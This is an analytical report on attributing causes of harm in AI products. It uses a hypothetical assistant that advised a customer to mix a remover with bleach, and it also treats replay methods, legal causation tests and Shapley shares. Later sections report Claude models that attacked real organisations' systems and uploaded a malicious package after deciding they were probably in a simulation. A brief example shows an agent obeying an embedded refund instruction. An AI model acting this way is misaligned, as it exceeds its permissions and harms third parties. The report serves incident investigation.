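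| 3 June | The supplier adds the two-sentence limit to the system prompt | Prompt's change history |
| 20 August | A retailer employee edits the product sheet, which now calls the remover safe to combine with bleach | Sheet's edit history |
| 29 September, 10:02:07 | The customer asks how to remove mould and limescale in one go | Supplier's session log |
| 10:02:08 | The search returns three passages, one with the false statement | Supplier's search log |
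| 10:02:09 | The scaffold sends the system prompt, question and passages to the model | Supplier's and provider's logs, which match |
| 10:02:12 | The model tells the customer to mix the two products and gives no warning | Provider's raw output |
| 10:02:13 | The guard scores the answer 0.3 for danger and passes it | Guard's log |
| 10:02:14 | The answer appears on the customer's screen unchanged | Supplier's session log |
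| 1 October, morning | The products arrive, and the customer mixes them and breathes in chlorine gas | Customer's account |
| 1 October, afternoon | A hospital admits the customer | Customer's account |

The timeline rules out three explanations. The provider's log contains the answer, so no other company's model wrote it. The dangerous instruction is in the raw output, so the scaffold did not create it by cutting or rewriting the text. The false statement was in the sheet before the conversation began, so the model did not invent it.

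These hypotheses remain open:

- With a correct sheet, the model would have warned the customer.
- The model would have recommended the mixture even with a correct sheet, or with none.
- The model would have added a warning if the system prompt had allowed a third sentence.
- The sheet and the two-sentence limit produced the answer only in combination.
- The model usually warns people in this situation, and this answer was a rare result of chance in the choice of words.
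- A stricter threshold would have blocked the answer without blocking a great deal of harmless advice.
- The customer would have mixed the products without the assistant's advice.

Several of these hypotheses could be true together. The timeline alone cannot show which are true, because it records a single run and each hypothesis concerns what would have happened under other conditions or what usually happens. The investigator can test all but the last by rerunning the recorded case with one component changed at a time. For the last, the main evidence is the customer's own account.

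## Testing the model's part by replay

Replay means running the recorded case repeatedly, unchanged or with one component changed, and counting how often the harmful output recurs. It comes closer to the but-for test than reading a trace, because it shows how the product answers with a correct sheet or another model. The same model can answer the same question differently each time, so replay gives a rate of harmful outputs. Applying that rate to one customer's conversation requires further assumptions.

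### Setting up the reruns

The investigator first freezes the recorded state. In the cleaning-products case, this is the exact text that reached the model on 29 September (the system prompt, the customer's question and three retrieved passages), along with the model version and the sampling settings. The search must not run again, because the retailer has since corrected the sheet. Chawla and Koul (2026), in *Chronicle*, call this cut-point replay, in which the software reuses recorded results for some steps and runs the others live. They turned six recorded failures into tests, all of which failed on faulty code and passed on harmless changes. But they simulated the model, so their benchmark doesn't show how much a real model's answers vary.

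Before the first rerun, the investigator should write down what counts as a harmful answer. Here it could be any answer that tells the customer to use the two products together without warning about toxic gas. Graders should not know which setting produced each answer.

The investigator then runs the unchanged case many times, changes one component, and runs the changed case the same number of times. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) defines five operations on a step of a run: sample the model's decision again with nothing changed, force a particular decision, replace a tool's result, edit the history the model reads, or swap in another model from that step on. The first operation gives the baseline for the others.

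Each replay should change only the element being tested. To test the effect of the false statement, the investigator corrects that sentence in the recorded passage and leaves the rest alone. To test the two-sentence limit, the investigator uses a neutral prompt that drops the limit but keeps the supplier's other instructions. Deleting the whole prompt would mix the effect of the limit with the effects of those other instructions. Turning off the search tool is a separate test of what the model recommends from its training alone.

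In products that act in many steps, redrawing an early step also redraws every later one, so an irrelevant early step can appear to matter. Shah therefore looks for the last step at which redrawing still changes the outcome. In one example, a support agent reads a message with an embedded instruction to issue a refund, decides to obey and then issues the refund. The method selects the decision, because the refund call only carries it out. Shah has validated the method only on small artificial systems with a planted cause.

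Anthropic studied real incidents in September 2026 by making single changes to transcripts. During cybersecurity tests, a misconfiguration had connected several Claude models to the internet, and they attacked real organisations' systems. The investigators cut the transcripts at key points, edited them and sampled new continuations. Claude Opus 4.7 acted against a real company's website in about 69% of unmodified reruns. The rate was about 67% when they added a record showing a years-old business. It fell to about 23% with a banner stating that access was not permitted, and to zero with a firmer note in the user's turn. The model's actions therefore seem to have depended more on signs of permission than on signs that the company was real.

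Anthropic used language models as graders and could not check all of the graders' decisions by hand. It trusts comparisons between settings more than absolute rates, because a grader that is too strict in one setting will usually be too strict in the others.

### One hundred reruns per setting

Suppose the investigator runs the cleaning-products case 100 times in each of four settings. The reference model is a rival company's model of about the same age and price.

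| Setting | Harmful answers in 100 runs | Fall in the rate, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 62 | |
| Reference model | 20 | 0.42 (0.30 to 0.54) |
| Corrected sheet | 9 | 0.53 (0.42 to 0.64) |
| Neutral prompt | 30 | 0.32 (0.19 to 0.45) |

If p1 is the harmful rate in the unchanged case, p0 the rate after the change and n the number of runs in each setting, the usual approximate interval is:

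(p1 − p0) ± 1.96 × √[p1(1 − p1)/n + p0(1 − p0)/n]

For the model, the standard error is about 0.063, so chance is a poor explanation for a difference of 0.42. With only 10 runs per setting and the same proportions, the 95% confidence interval would run from 0.03 to 0.81.

The unchanged case produced a safe answer 38 times, so an engineer who reran it once would have had a 38% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

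The replays show that the recorded answer was typical of this model in this situation. Correcting the sheet would usually have prevented it, and so would allowing a third sentence, though less often. But the model recommended the mixture without a warning nine times when its input contained nothing false, which weakens the provider's argument that the model merely followed the sheet.

A recorded outcome can also be atypical. In one of Anthropic's incidents, an internal research model stopped its attack after recognising the name of a real company. When the investigators reran the model from that point for up to 10 actions, it stopped in only 5.5% of runs, so the original outcome may have been lucky.

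Comparing rates of rare harmful answers takes many runs. If the true rates were 2% for the original model and 1% for the reference model, the investigator would need about 2,300 runs per setting for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A low rate does not rule out the model as a cause of harm, since a popular product may answer the same kind of question thousands of times a day.

### The probability of necessity

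The difference of 0.42 describes many conversations like this one. The but-for test concerns a single conversation in which the harmful answer did occur. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define the probability of necessity as the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without a factor, given that both the factor and the outcome did occur. Under two assumptions, it is:

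PN = (p1 − p0) / p1

For the model, this is (0.62 − 0.20) / 0.62, or about 0.68, compared with 0.85 for the sheet and 0.52 for the prompt. Using the formula amounts to assuming that 20 of the original model's 62 harmful answers would also have been harmful with the reference model, and that the other 42 would not.

The first assumption, no confounding, is that nothing else that affects the answer differs between the settings. A careful replay meets this by design. The second, monotonicity, is that switching to the reference model never turns a safe answer into a harmful one. Nobody can check this directly, because no conversation happens under both models at once. If 5 of the reference model's 20 harmful answers came in runs where the original model would have been safe, then only 15 of the original model's 62 would have happened anyway, and the probability of necessity would be 47/62, or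 0.76. Without monotonicity, the formula gives only a lower bound, and the upper bound is 1 for all three components.

It is unclear what "the same run with another model" means, because models choose each word partly at random and the two models do not share random draws. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Watson and Beckers, 2026) treats the process as inherently random. If no hidden factor influences the answer, the original model's harmful answer is no evidence of what the reference model would have written. The probability of necessity is then 1 − p0, the rate at which the changed product answers safely. That gives 0.80 for the model, 0.91 for the sheet and 0.70 for the prompt.

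In such a process, monotonicity would require either that the original model always gives the harmful answer or that the reference model never does. Neither was true in the reruns. The original formula still gives a lower bound on either account, so the investigator can report "at least 0.68" for the model, with a sampling range of about 0.51 to 0.79 from 100 runs. For the prompt the range is 0.32 to 0.65, so the data do not show that the two-sentence limit was more likely than not to have been necessary.

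Tian and Pearl note that courts have often treated a relative risk (p1/p0) above 2 as a criterion for legal responsibility, because it means a probability of necessity above one half. The model's relative risk is 3.1, which gives a probability of necessity of roughly 0.68, but this is for the answer, not the injury. If there is a 70% chance that the customer would not have mixed the products without the advice, and a safe answer would have had the same effect as no advice, the figure for the injury is roughly 0.68 × 0.7, or 0.47. That falls just short of "more probable" in the draft guidance, but it could easily count as a reasonable likelihood.

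The three probabilities add up to about 2.05 because each one comes from changing a single component while leaving the others as they were. On the formula's assumptions, the reference model would have prevented 42 of the 62 harmful answers and the corrected sheet 53. These add up to 95, which is 33 more than 62, so there must be at least 33 answers that either change alone would have prevented, and these count fully towards both components.

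For the same reason, the figures are not shares of blame. A provider might divide 0.68 by 2.05 and claim that its model was only 33% responsible. If the investigator then found that a stricter guard would have blocked every harmful answer, the total would rise to about 3.05 and the model's "share" would fall to 22%, though the model had not changed. Dividing an effect between components requires reruns that change several of them together.

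### Choosing the comparison

The figure of 0.68 depends on the choice of reference model. With the same incident and the same original model, other comparisons might give these results:

| Comparison | Harmful answers in 100 runs | PN | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider's previous version | 58 | 0.06 | Did the latest release add to the danger? |
| A rival's model | 20 | 0.68 | Would another supplier's model have been safer here? |
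| A safer version of the same model | 5 | 0.92 | Would repairing this model have prevented the answer? |
| No answer | 0 | 1.00 | Did the harmful words come from the model? |

An older version is the right comparison after a suspicious update. In this example, the release changed almost nothing, so the provider should not expect a rollback to fix the problem. But the low figure does not show that the model played no part, because both versions could be dangerous. A provider that compared its model only with a poor predecessor could conclude every time that the model was not at fault.

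A rival's model better shows what was achievable when the supplier built the product, which matters for judging fault. It has a similar weakness, because models trained on similar text may share a flaw, and each company could then use the others' models to clear its own. The supplier may also have written its prompts and scaffold to suit the original model. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that changing only the scaffold altered the same model's success rate by up to 0.267, or 4 tasks out of 15. One scaffold tripled the gap between two Claude models. With so few tasks, much of this could be noise, but it is a reason to run the comparison in the scaffold the customer used and not to generalise beyond it.

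A safer version of the same model fits the draft guidance best, because the guidance's but-for test removes the malfunction and leaves the system in place. Deciding how safe that version should be is difficult. After an incident, engineers could train a version on the question involved until it never gave the harmful answer, but then the probability of necessity would be 1 for almost any incident. A version with better general safety training, made by developers who had not seen the case, would be fairer.

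Comparing a harmful answer with no answer always gives a probability of 1, even when no model could reasonably have avoided that answer. The comparison becomes useful at the next link in the causal chain, where the investigator asks what the customer would have done without the assistant.

Anthropic's study shows how much this choice can matter with real models. The investigators used nine Claude models to continue the incident transcripts for one turn. When rerun from the point where it had committed itself to uploading a malicious software package, Claude Mythos 5 went ahead about 77% of the time. Most of the other models did so in 33% to 47% of reruns, Mythos 5.1 in about 15% and Opus 5 in none. By the formula above, the probability of necessity for Mythos 5 is roughly 0.4 to 0.6 against most of the others, 0.8 against Mythos 5.1 and 1 against Opus 5.

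A newer model can be less safe than an older one, so the choice of reference model can change the result. In reruns of the internal research model's transcript, that model and the newer Opus 5 both went ahead nearly every time, while the older Opus 4.6 did so only about 15% of the time. An investigator would conclude that the choice of model made no difference if the reference were Opus 5, but that it mattered a great deal if the reference were Opus 4.6. Investigators should therefore choose the comparisons before seeing any results, and report all of them. For the EU reporting duty, an effect near zero against an older version or a rival should not outweigh a large effect against a safer version.

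### Retrieval errors and generation errors

Engineers often try to distinguish retrieval failures from generation failures without rerunning the system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) proposes a rule based on two scores. Context recall measures how much of the information needed for a correct answer was in the retrieved text, and faithfulness measures how closely the answer keeps to that text. The rule classifies low recall as a retrieval failure, whatever the faithfulness score, and adequate recall with low faithfulness as a generation failure. If both scores are adequate, the reference answer or the grader is probably wrong, and a person should review the case.

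On 600 simulated wrong answers, each with a planted cause, the rule attributed 306 to retrieval and 260 to generation, and left 34 undecided. It matched the planted cause 91% of the time. In a real product, a language model has to estimate both scores, and its mistakes carry over into the attribution.

Other schemes add stages between the search and the answer. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) separates out packing failures, in which the evidence is missing from the final text the scaffold assembles for the model. *FAIR-RAG* (2025) traced 32.5% of one system's errors to retrieval, 31.0% to generation and 36.5% to the system's decision-making modules, such as the one that filters evidence. When errors are split this evenly, an investigator has no good reason to presume either a search problem or a model problem.

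The two-score rule handles the cleaning-products case poorly. Recall was low because the retrieved text did not say that the remover must never be mixed with bleach, so the rule classifies the failure as a retrieval error. But the search found the right sheet, and the sheet itself was false. The rule also ignores the model's part whenever recall is low. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) avoids this with a category called abstention failure, for cases in which the model gave a wrong answer when it should have declined to answer. The reruns support considering the model's part, since the reference model received the same false sheet and gave a third as many harmful answers.

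The original model may well have learned in training that bleach and acid are dangerous together and still relied on the sheet. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) used classifiers to detect whether an answer came from a model's memory or from the supplied text. When either source was enough, models used the text 87.1% of the time. Errors rose by up to about 70% when models relied on misleading text for questions that needed knowledge from memory, compared with about 30% when they relied on memory although the answer was in the text. The tendency to rely on documents is therefore a property of the model that its provider can measure before release.

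An investigator can find out which passage mattered by deleting one at a time. *Does the Selected Object Reach the Reader?* (2026) compares the intact input with one that lacks the relevant passage and adds a sham deletion as a control, with three repeats of each. Models had earlier answered all 64 of its questions correctly with the passage and incorrectly without it, so the measured effect is probably larger than usual. For the shopping assistant, the sham would delete one of the other two passages. If that reduced harmful answers just as much, the false sheet would not be the explanation.

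ContextCite, a method that *SelfCite* (2025) describes, deletes sentences and measures how probable the original answer remains. Thirty sentences allow more than a billion combinations of deletions, so the method tries a small random sample and fits a simple linear model that gives each sentence a weight. To reduce computation, *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) tries to predict the effects of deletions from attention weights, which indicate how a model uses earlier words when it chooses the next one. Earlier attention-based methods were accurate for some models and highly inaccurate for others.

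ContextCite measures support for the model's original wording rather than for the harmful advice itself. Without the false sentence, the model might still recommend the mixture in other words. These methods are best for choosing which sentence to edit in a full replay.

### Variation between identical runs

Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most likely next word, does not ensure that a hosted model gives the same answer each time. *GYROval* (2026) cites an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 runs at temperature zero produced 80 different answers. The answers varied because servers process requests in batches, and the batch a request is in slightly alters the arithmetic. When the lab used software that removed this effect, all 1,000 answers were identical. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that this kind of numerical noise matters most for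 words with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8 and is negligible near 0 or 1.

Temperature zero would be the wrong setting unless the product used it. The 62% rate describes the model at the product's own settings. At temperature zero, the reruns would usually repeat the most likely answer, so the rate could move close to 0 or 100%.

Products that take many steps can vary much more, because an early difference affects everything after it. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) ran six set-ups of coding agents ten times each and found that the score from a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), one agent's scores on the same task ranged from 0 to 0.679, even though every run began from an identical state. But a recent model can be very consistent. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got the same score in all five runs on 48 of 50 computer tasks.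 The investigator therefore has to measure how much each product varies before deciding how many times to rerun it.

A frozen state can also be incomplete without anyone noticing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools fail at random, then restored a copy of each. When the failure rate was 5%, 9 of the 24 copies behaved differently from the original run, and when it was 20%, 20 of them did. The saved files had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided which tool calls failed, and saving it removed every difference. Five copies of the same state always agreed with one another, so comparing copies would not have revealed the fault.

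They recommend measuring how closely an unedited replay matches the original run before interpreting any edited one. Exact repetition may be impossible on another company's servers. In their small check, a hosted model reproduced none of four identical calls, while a server they controlled reproduced all 34. Investigators of a hosted model therefore have to compare rates, but a single recorded answer doesn't provide a rate to compare with that of 100 reruns. They can instead replay a few hundred ordinary conversations from the same week and check that features such as the share of answers with a warning match the logs.

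### Retired models and changed tools

*NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for AI agents, treats rerunning a prompt on a hosted model a month later as a new experiment. If the provider has retired the version that answered the customer, usually only the provider can restore it, and testing its successor doesn't establish how the retired version behaves.

Some replay software avoids the problem by storing the model's replies. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) stores each reply under a hash of the complete request and returns it whenever the same request recurs. This makes the replay exact, but because it makes no new model call, it can test a change to the scaffold but cannot test the model. Matching replies show only that the storage works, so a provider could not use them as evidence that its model is consistent.

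Tools cause a different problem, because stored results are enough only until a change leads the model to make a request that is not in the record. For example, the reference model might search the catalogue for a single product that removes both mould and limescale, which the original model never did. The investigator can then stop the run, use a private copy of the catalogue as it was in September, or have another model invent a plausible result. Anthropic used simulated results for its longer reruns and warns that they may produce unrepresentative behaviour. Shah excludes tools with side effects, because 100 reruns of a purchase could place 100 orders.

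*CausalFlow* (2026) changes one step of a failed run, reruns everything after it and checks whether the failure disappears. This repaired a substantial fraction of failed runs on four benchmarks, in mathematics, programming, web-based questions and medical browsing, where reruns are harmless. A company whose product sends emails or moves money would first need a realistic test copy of those services.

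### Long conversations

Replay is easy in the cleaning-products case because the customer asked one question. It is harder in a long conversation, where the user's later messages respond to what the model wrote. If the reference model had answered the first message differently, the user might never have sent the second.

One solution is to keep the recorded conversation up to the harmful turn and let the reference model continue from there. Anthropic did this in a study of user wellbeing, using real conversations about suicide, self-harm and other mental health struggles in which older Claude models had sometimes responded badly. Claude Opus 4.5 continued them appropriately 91% of the time, compared with 73% for Sonnet 4.5 and 36% for Opus 4.1. Anthropic notes that this measures whether a model can recover from an earlier model's replies rather than how well it would have handled the conversation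 from the start.

This design probably understates the original model's part, because the reference model inherits the original's words and tends to continue in the same direction. In the cybersecurity incidents, a reminder to stay within the task's limits made Claude Mythos 5 stop in 90% of reruns when the reminder came last in the input, but in 40% when three of the model's own turns followed it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which models were 23 to 93 percentage points more likely to correct a false claim when it appeared to come from a user, a tool or a memory file instead of their own reasoning.

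The alternative is to start again with a simulated user or environment, which Anthropic also did for the cybersecurity incidents. Over 150 runs, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82%, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. No model started from another's mistakes, but the program simulating the environment actively tried to provoke bad behaviour, so the absolute rates are probably too high. Mythos 5 came out as more dangerous than Mythos 5.1 in both designs, and that agreement is better evidence than either set of percentages. The designs disagree about Opus 5, which went ahead more often than Mythos 5 when it continued the internal research model's transcript.

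## Judging cases with several causes

The replays so far changed one component at a time. The but-for test works the same way, and both can give the wrong result when something else in the product would have caused the same harm.

Suppose the shop in the cleaning-products case used two models from different companies. One wrote the chat answer, and the other wrote the instructions the shop emailed with the order. Both models had the false product sheet as input, and both texts instructed the customer to mix the two products. She would have mixed them on either instruction alone, so under the but-for test neither model caused her injury, and neither provider would have anything to report.

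### Where the but-for test fails

Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, illustrate duplicative causation with two fires, each big enough to destroy a house, that merge and burn it down. In pre-emptive causation, the first fire destroys the house before the second arrives. Under the but-for test, neither fire is a cause in either case, which they consider contrary to common sense and to court decisions. They also argue that such cases are not rare.

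A product with a fallback model can produce the second kind of case. Suppose the scaffold calls the fallback whenever the main model declines to answer, and replay shows that the fallback would also have told the customer to mix the products. The main model's provider can then argue that a refusal would have changed nothing. But if the main model had given a sound answer, the scaffold would have shown it and never called the fallback. Comparing the harmful answer with a sound one, as the draft guidance's wording supports, therefore solves this case but not the case of the chat and the email.

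The but-for test can also fail for safeguards. It works when a single guard model misses a dangerous answer. The injury would not have happened if the guard had blocked the answer or if the main model had not written it, so the guard's miss and the model's answer are both causes. Now suppose a bug had also disconnected the scaffold's blocking function, so that a flag from the guard would have had no effect. The guard's maker can point to the bug, and the software supplier can reply that the guard never raised a flag. Neither failure is a but-for cause, although both layers of protection failed. This dispute does not help the main model's provider, because the injury still depended on its model's answer.

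One attempted repair is to describe the harm in more detail, which the draft guidance's phrase "harm in its concrete form" might seem to allow. If the investigator describes the injury as one that followed a chat answer and an email, both become necessary for the injury as described. Wright and Puppe object that this assumes the conclusion. If the description mentioned the victim's hat, the same technique would make the hat a cause.

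Another repair, known in Germany as the formula of alternatives, counts each of several conditions as a cause if the effect would still occur with any one of them removed but not with all of them removed. This gives the right result for the chat and the email, but it also counts the fallback model as a cause, although that model wrote nothing. Ludwig Traeger, who first discussed the formula in 1904, rejected it because it fails in cases of pre-emption.

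### The NESS test

Under the NESS (necessary element of a sufficient set) test, a condition is a cause if it belongs to a set of existing conditions that were together enough to produce the effect, and the set would not have been enough without it. According to *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law*, the legal scholar Richard Wright proposed the test in 1985, building on work by Hart and Honoré and by Mackie.

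To apply the test to the chat answer, the investigator lists the answer, the two products in the customer's home, her trust in the shop's advice and the fact that she noticed no warning. Together, these conditions were enough for the injury without the email. Without the chat answer, the remaining conditions are not enough, so the model that wrote it is a cause. Replacing the chat answer with the email in this list shows that the second model is also a cause. The fallback model is not a cause, because any sufficient set that included it would also have to include its answer appearing on the screen, which never happened.

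The test also covers failures to act. Wright explains in *Causation (Contribution) and the “No Worse Off” Limitation on Liability* that an omission usually contributes to a result through the failure of a process that would have prevented it. In this case, the guard is supposed to flag the answer and the scaffold is then supposed to block it. When both steps are faulty, the test has two possible readings. The missed flag and the disconnected block were each enough to defeat the process, which suggests that both are causes. But the process stopped at the missed flag and never reached the block, which suggests that only the guard's failure is a cause. An investigator should state which reading the report uses.

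NESS is hard to apply to a component that works partly at random, because it requires a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. The model, the sheet and the prompt together produced a harmful answer in 62 of 100 reruns, so they were not sufficient for one. Adding the random draws behind the harmful answer would make the set sufficient, but the investigator usually cannot repeat those draws with a correct sheet to see whether the false one was necessary. NESS is therefore most useful for judging whether the answer caused the injury. To judge whether the components caused the answer, the investigator still has to rely on the rates of harmful answers in reruns.

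Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, judged that no critic had undermined the core of Wright's theory. Wright (2021), in *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes*, reports that academics generally accept the NESS test and that courts that know of it increasingly do too, though he is assessing his own test. In the EU, the Code of Practice's wording is compatible with NESS, but the draft guidance uses the but-for test.

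Wright and Puppe treat the argument that the harm would have happened anyway as a possible limit on legal responsibility, and complain that people often confuse this limit with the test for causation. The limit applies when the injury would almost certainly have occurred through some other condition for which nobody is legally responsible. A provider can raise the argument when someone claims compensation, but it is a poor reason not to report.

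### Halpern and Pearl's account of actual causation

Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, keep the idea of removing a possible cause to see whether the effect disappears, but they let the investigator change other facts at the same time. They describe a case with variables and equations. Let C be 1 if the chat told the customer to mix the products, E be 1 if the email did, and H be 1 if she was injured:

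H = C or E

The chat's instruction (C = 1) is an actual cause of the injury (H = 1) if three conditions hold:

1. Both happened.
2. There is some setting of the other variables, called a contingency, under which changing C would have prevented the injury. Under the same contingency, the injury must still occur if C keeps its actual value. This must remain true if the investigator undoes any part of the contingency or returns any of the variables on the path from C to H to their actual values.
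3. The cause contains nothing superfluous. "The chat's instruction and the cheerful tone" would fail if the instruction alone were enough.

In the contingency where the email gave no such instruction (E = 0), the injury happens if the chat gave one (C = 1) but not if it didn't (C = 0). The chat's instruction is therefore a cause, and by the same reasoning so is the email's.

Pre-emption requires more variables. If the equations include only whether each model was ready to give the dangerous answer, the main model and the fallback look the same, and both count as causes. The investigator has to add whose answer appeared on the screen. The injury then depends on the fallback only if the investigator imagines that the main model declined. But the second condition also requires the injury to occur in that scenario when "the fallback's answer appeared" is reset to its actual value, "no". With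 neither answer on the screen, the injury does not occur, so the fallback is not a cause.

Halpern and Pearl conclude from such cases that we can show one potential cause pre-empted another only if some fact would have been different had the other been the actual cause. In their example, this fact is the side from which a bullet entered a victim. In a composite product, it is often the router's record or the log of what appeared on the screen.

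Halpern and Pearl's definition also avoids some false positives. In another of their examples, heavy rain in April stops a forest from burning in May, and lightning sets it alight in June. The rain is a cause of the fire happening in June instead of May, but not of there being a fire. Similarly, if the guard correctly blocked the dangerous answer on Monday but the customer got it by asking again on Tuesday, Tuesday's injury "in its concrete form" would not have happened without Monday's block. A literal but-for test would therefore count a working safeguard as a cause of the injury, while Halpern and Pearl's definition counts it as a cause only of the injury's timing.

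Causation is not always transitive on this account, which matters for a law that covers indirect causes. Suppose a patient with a non-fatal illness receives medicine on Monday and so does not receive it on Tuesday, when a second dose would have been fatal. Monday's treatment caused the lack of treatment on Tuesday, which caused the patient to be alive on Wednesday. Yet Monday's treatment did not cause the patient to be alive, because the patient would have survived without it. An investigator who has shown that each link in a chain is causal must still test whether the first event caused the final harm.

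The result depends on which variables the investigator includes. When a doctor in a hospital of 100 forgets to treat a patient, the other 99 doctors also don't treat the patient, and they count as causes if the equations include them. Likewise, every guard model that the software supplier could have bought did not stop the answer, and would count as a cause if included. It is reasonable to include only the safeguards that the product had or that someone had a duty to add.

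The opposite mistake, which favours the model provider, is to leave the model out of the variables. Under the Halpern-Pearl definition, only variables in the equations can be causes, so anything left in the background, like the oxygen in a forest fire, cannot be one. A report that assumes "the model relies on documents" and analyses only the documents has therefore excluded the model as a cause before the analysis begins. Halpern and Pearl consider this dependence on the choice of variables an advantage, because it focuses the argument on which description of the case is better. That is fair, provided that the report lists its variables. It should also name the version of the definition it uses, because *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) revised it.

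### Degree of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn this yes-or-no definition into a number. Let k be the smallest number of other facts that the investigator must change before the outcome depends on a given cause. The degree of responsibility of that cause is:

1 / (k + 1)

If a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5, each winning vote is decisive, so k is 0 and the degree is 1. If the result is 11 to 0, five other voters must switch before any one vote is decisive, so k is 5 and each vote's degree is 1/6. Anything that is not a cause has a degree of 0.

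| Case | But-for causes | Actual causes | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat and email both say to mix the products | Neither model | Both models | 1/2 each |
| Main model answers, with a dangerous fallback ready | None, if the alternative is a refusal | Main model | Main model 1/2 or 1; fallback 0 |
| One guard misses the main model's answer | Main model and guard | Main model and guard | 1 each |
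| Guard misses the answer and the block is disconnected | Main model | Main model, guard and block | Main model 1; guard and block 1/2 each |

The second row has two possible values because Chockler and Halpern allow the investigator to exclude unreasonable contingencies. The main model has a degree of 1 if the investigator may suppose that the model declined and the fallback's answer still did not appear, which contradicts how the scaffold works. If the investigator excludes that contingency, they have to change the fallback as well, and the degree is 1/2.

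These numbers are not shares, since they add up to 2 in the third row, and they don't measure uncertainty. Suppose a router sent the question to one of two models and nobody can tell which. Each model has an expected degree of 1/2, but only one of them is a cause. In the chat and email case, each model also has a degree of 1/2, but both are certainly causes. Readers couldn't tell these cases apart from a report that gave only the number.

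Chockler and Halpern distinguish blame from responsibility, defining it as the degree of responsibility that someone should have expected before acting. In a firing squad of ten where only one rifle has a live bullet and nobody knows which, the marksman with the live bullet has a responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but each has a blame of 1/10. They say their measures leave out intentions and alternative actions, which moral judgement needs to consider.

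Some evidence suggests that Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility matches ordinary intuitions. The survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which people judged members of a group who had counted triangles. The measure predicted their judgements better than a simple counterfactual model did. This suggests that readers will find the measure natural, but it doesn't give a regulator a reason to adopt it.

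### Dividing a joint effect

The degree of responsibility depends on how many facts must change, but not on how much each change alters the risk. The investigator needs to rerun the case with every combination of components to measure that effect. In the table below, M means that the original model stayed in place, S the false sheet and P the two-sentence prompt. If M, S or P is missing, the investigator used the reference model, the corrected sheet or the neutral prompt, respectively. Four of the rates come from the earlier replays, and the other four need another 100 reruns each.

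| Original components in place | Rate of harmful answers |
|---|---|
| None | 0.02 |
| M | 0.05 |
| S | 0.10 |
| P | 0.03 |
| M and S | 0.30 |
| M and P | 0.09 |
| S and P | 0.20 |
| M, S and P | 0.62 |

The three components together raise the rate by 0.60, from 0.02 to 0.62. Individually, they raise it by 0.03, 0.08 and 0.01, a total of 0.12. The other 0.48 comes from combinations, such as a model that treats documents as correct and a document that is wrong.

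The Shapley value is a way to divide the whole 0.60. The economist Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to share out the gains of a group among its members. The investigator imagines putting the original components back one at a time, notes how much each raises the rate when it arrives, and averages over every possible order. With three components there are six orders. The model comes first in two of them, last in two, and second in two, once after the sheet and once after the prompt:

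φ(M) = (2 × 0.03 + 0.20 + 0.06 + 2 × 0.42) / 6 ≈ 0.193

| Component | Rise when first | Rise when second | Rise when last | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.03 | 0.20 after the sheet, 0.06 after the prompt | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Sheet | 0.08 | 0.25 after the model, 0.17 after the prompt | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| Prompt | 0.01 | 0.04 after the model, 0.10 after the sheet | 0.32 | 0.13 |

The unrounded values add up to exactly 0.60, whereas the single-change results overlapped. With 100 reruns per setting, the 95% interval for the model's value is about 0.14 to 0.24.

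These figures don't show that the model was 32% responsible, the sheet 46% and the prompt 22%. The method gives each component its own separate effect and then splits the effect of every combination equally among the components involved. Equal division is a convention, and the reruns don't show that the model and the sheet should each be assigned half of their joint effect. The method also ignores duties. The false sheet was a mistake and the two-sentence limit was an ordinary design choice, but the calculation would be the same if it were the other way round.

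The shares also depend on which components are listed, as they did when a provider divided up the single-change figures. Adding the stricter guard as a fourth component lowers the model's value from 0.19 to 0.13 and its share from 32% to 21%. A provider could shrink the model's share further by listing more safeguards or by choosing a dangerous reference model.

Shapley values can also be the same for cases with different causal structures. Two models each get half of the effect whether either alone is enough to cause an injury or both are necessary. Chockler and Halpern's measure gives each model 1/2 if either is enough and 1 if both are necessary. The difference matters for prevention because repairing one model prevents the injury only if both are necessary.

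### Anthropic's incidents of 2026

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) was Anthropic's first account of the test incidents described earlier, in which a misconfiguration let Claude models reach real organisations' systems. On 30 July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of the models' alignment, so it saw the test set-up as the main problem.

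Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026) revised that view. It still names the configuration error as the "proximate cause", but adds that the error exposed a second failure, the models' own misaligned behaviour. The first account had relied heavily on what the models wrote about being in a simulation. After rerunning edited transcripts and examining the models' internal activity, Anthropic concluded that their reasoning was biased towards the belief that they were in one, and that they had acted recklessly.

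These incidents seem to have needed both the misconfiguration and the models' conduct, although the July account compared the two explanations as if they were rivals. Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended, so the misconfiguration was necessary. In reruns from the same points, some other Claude models stopped far more often, which suggests that the models' conduct was frequently necessary too. The phrase "proximate cause" can obscure this, because a reader could easily take it to mean the only cause that counts. Wright and Puppe list it among the legal terms that mix causation with decisions about responsibility.

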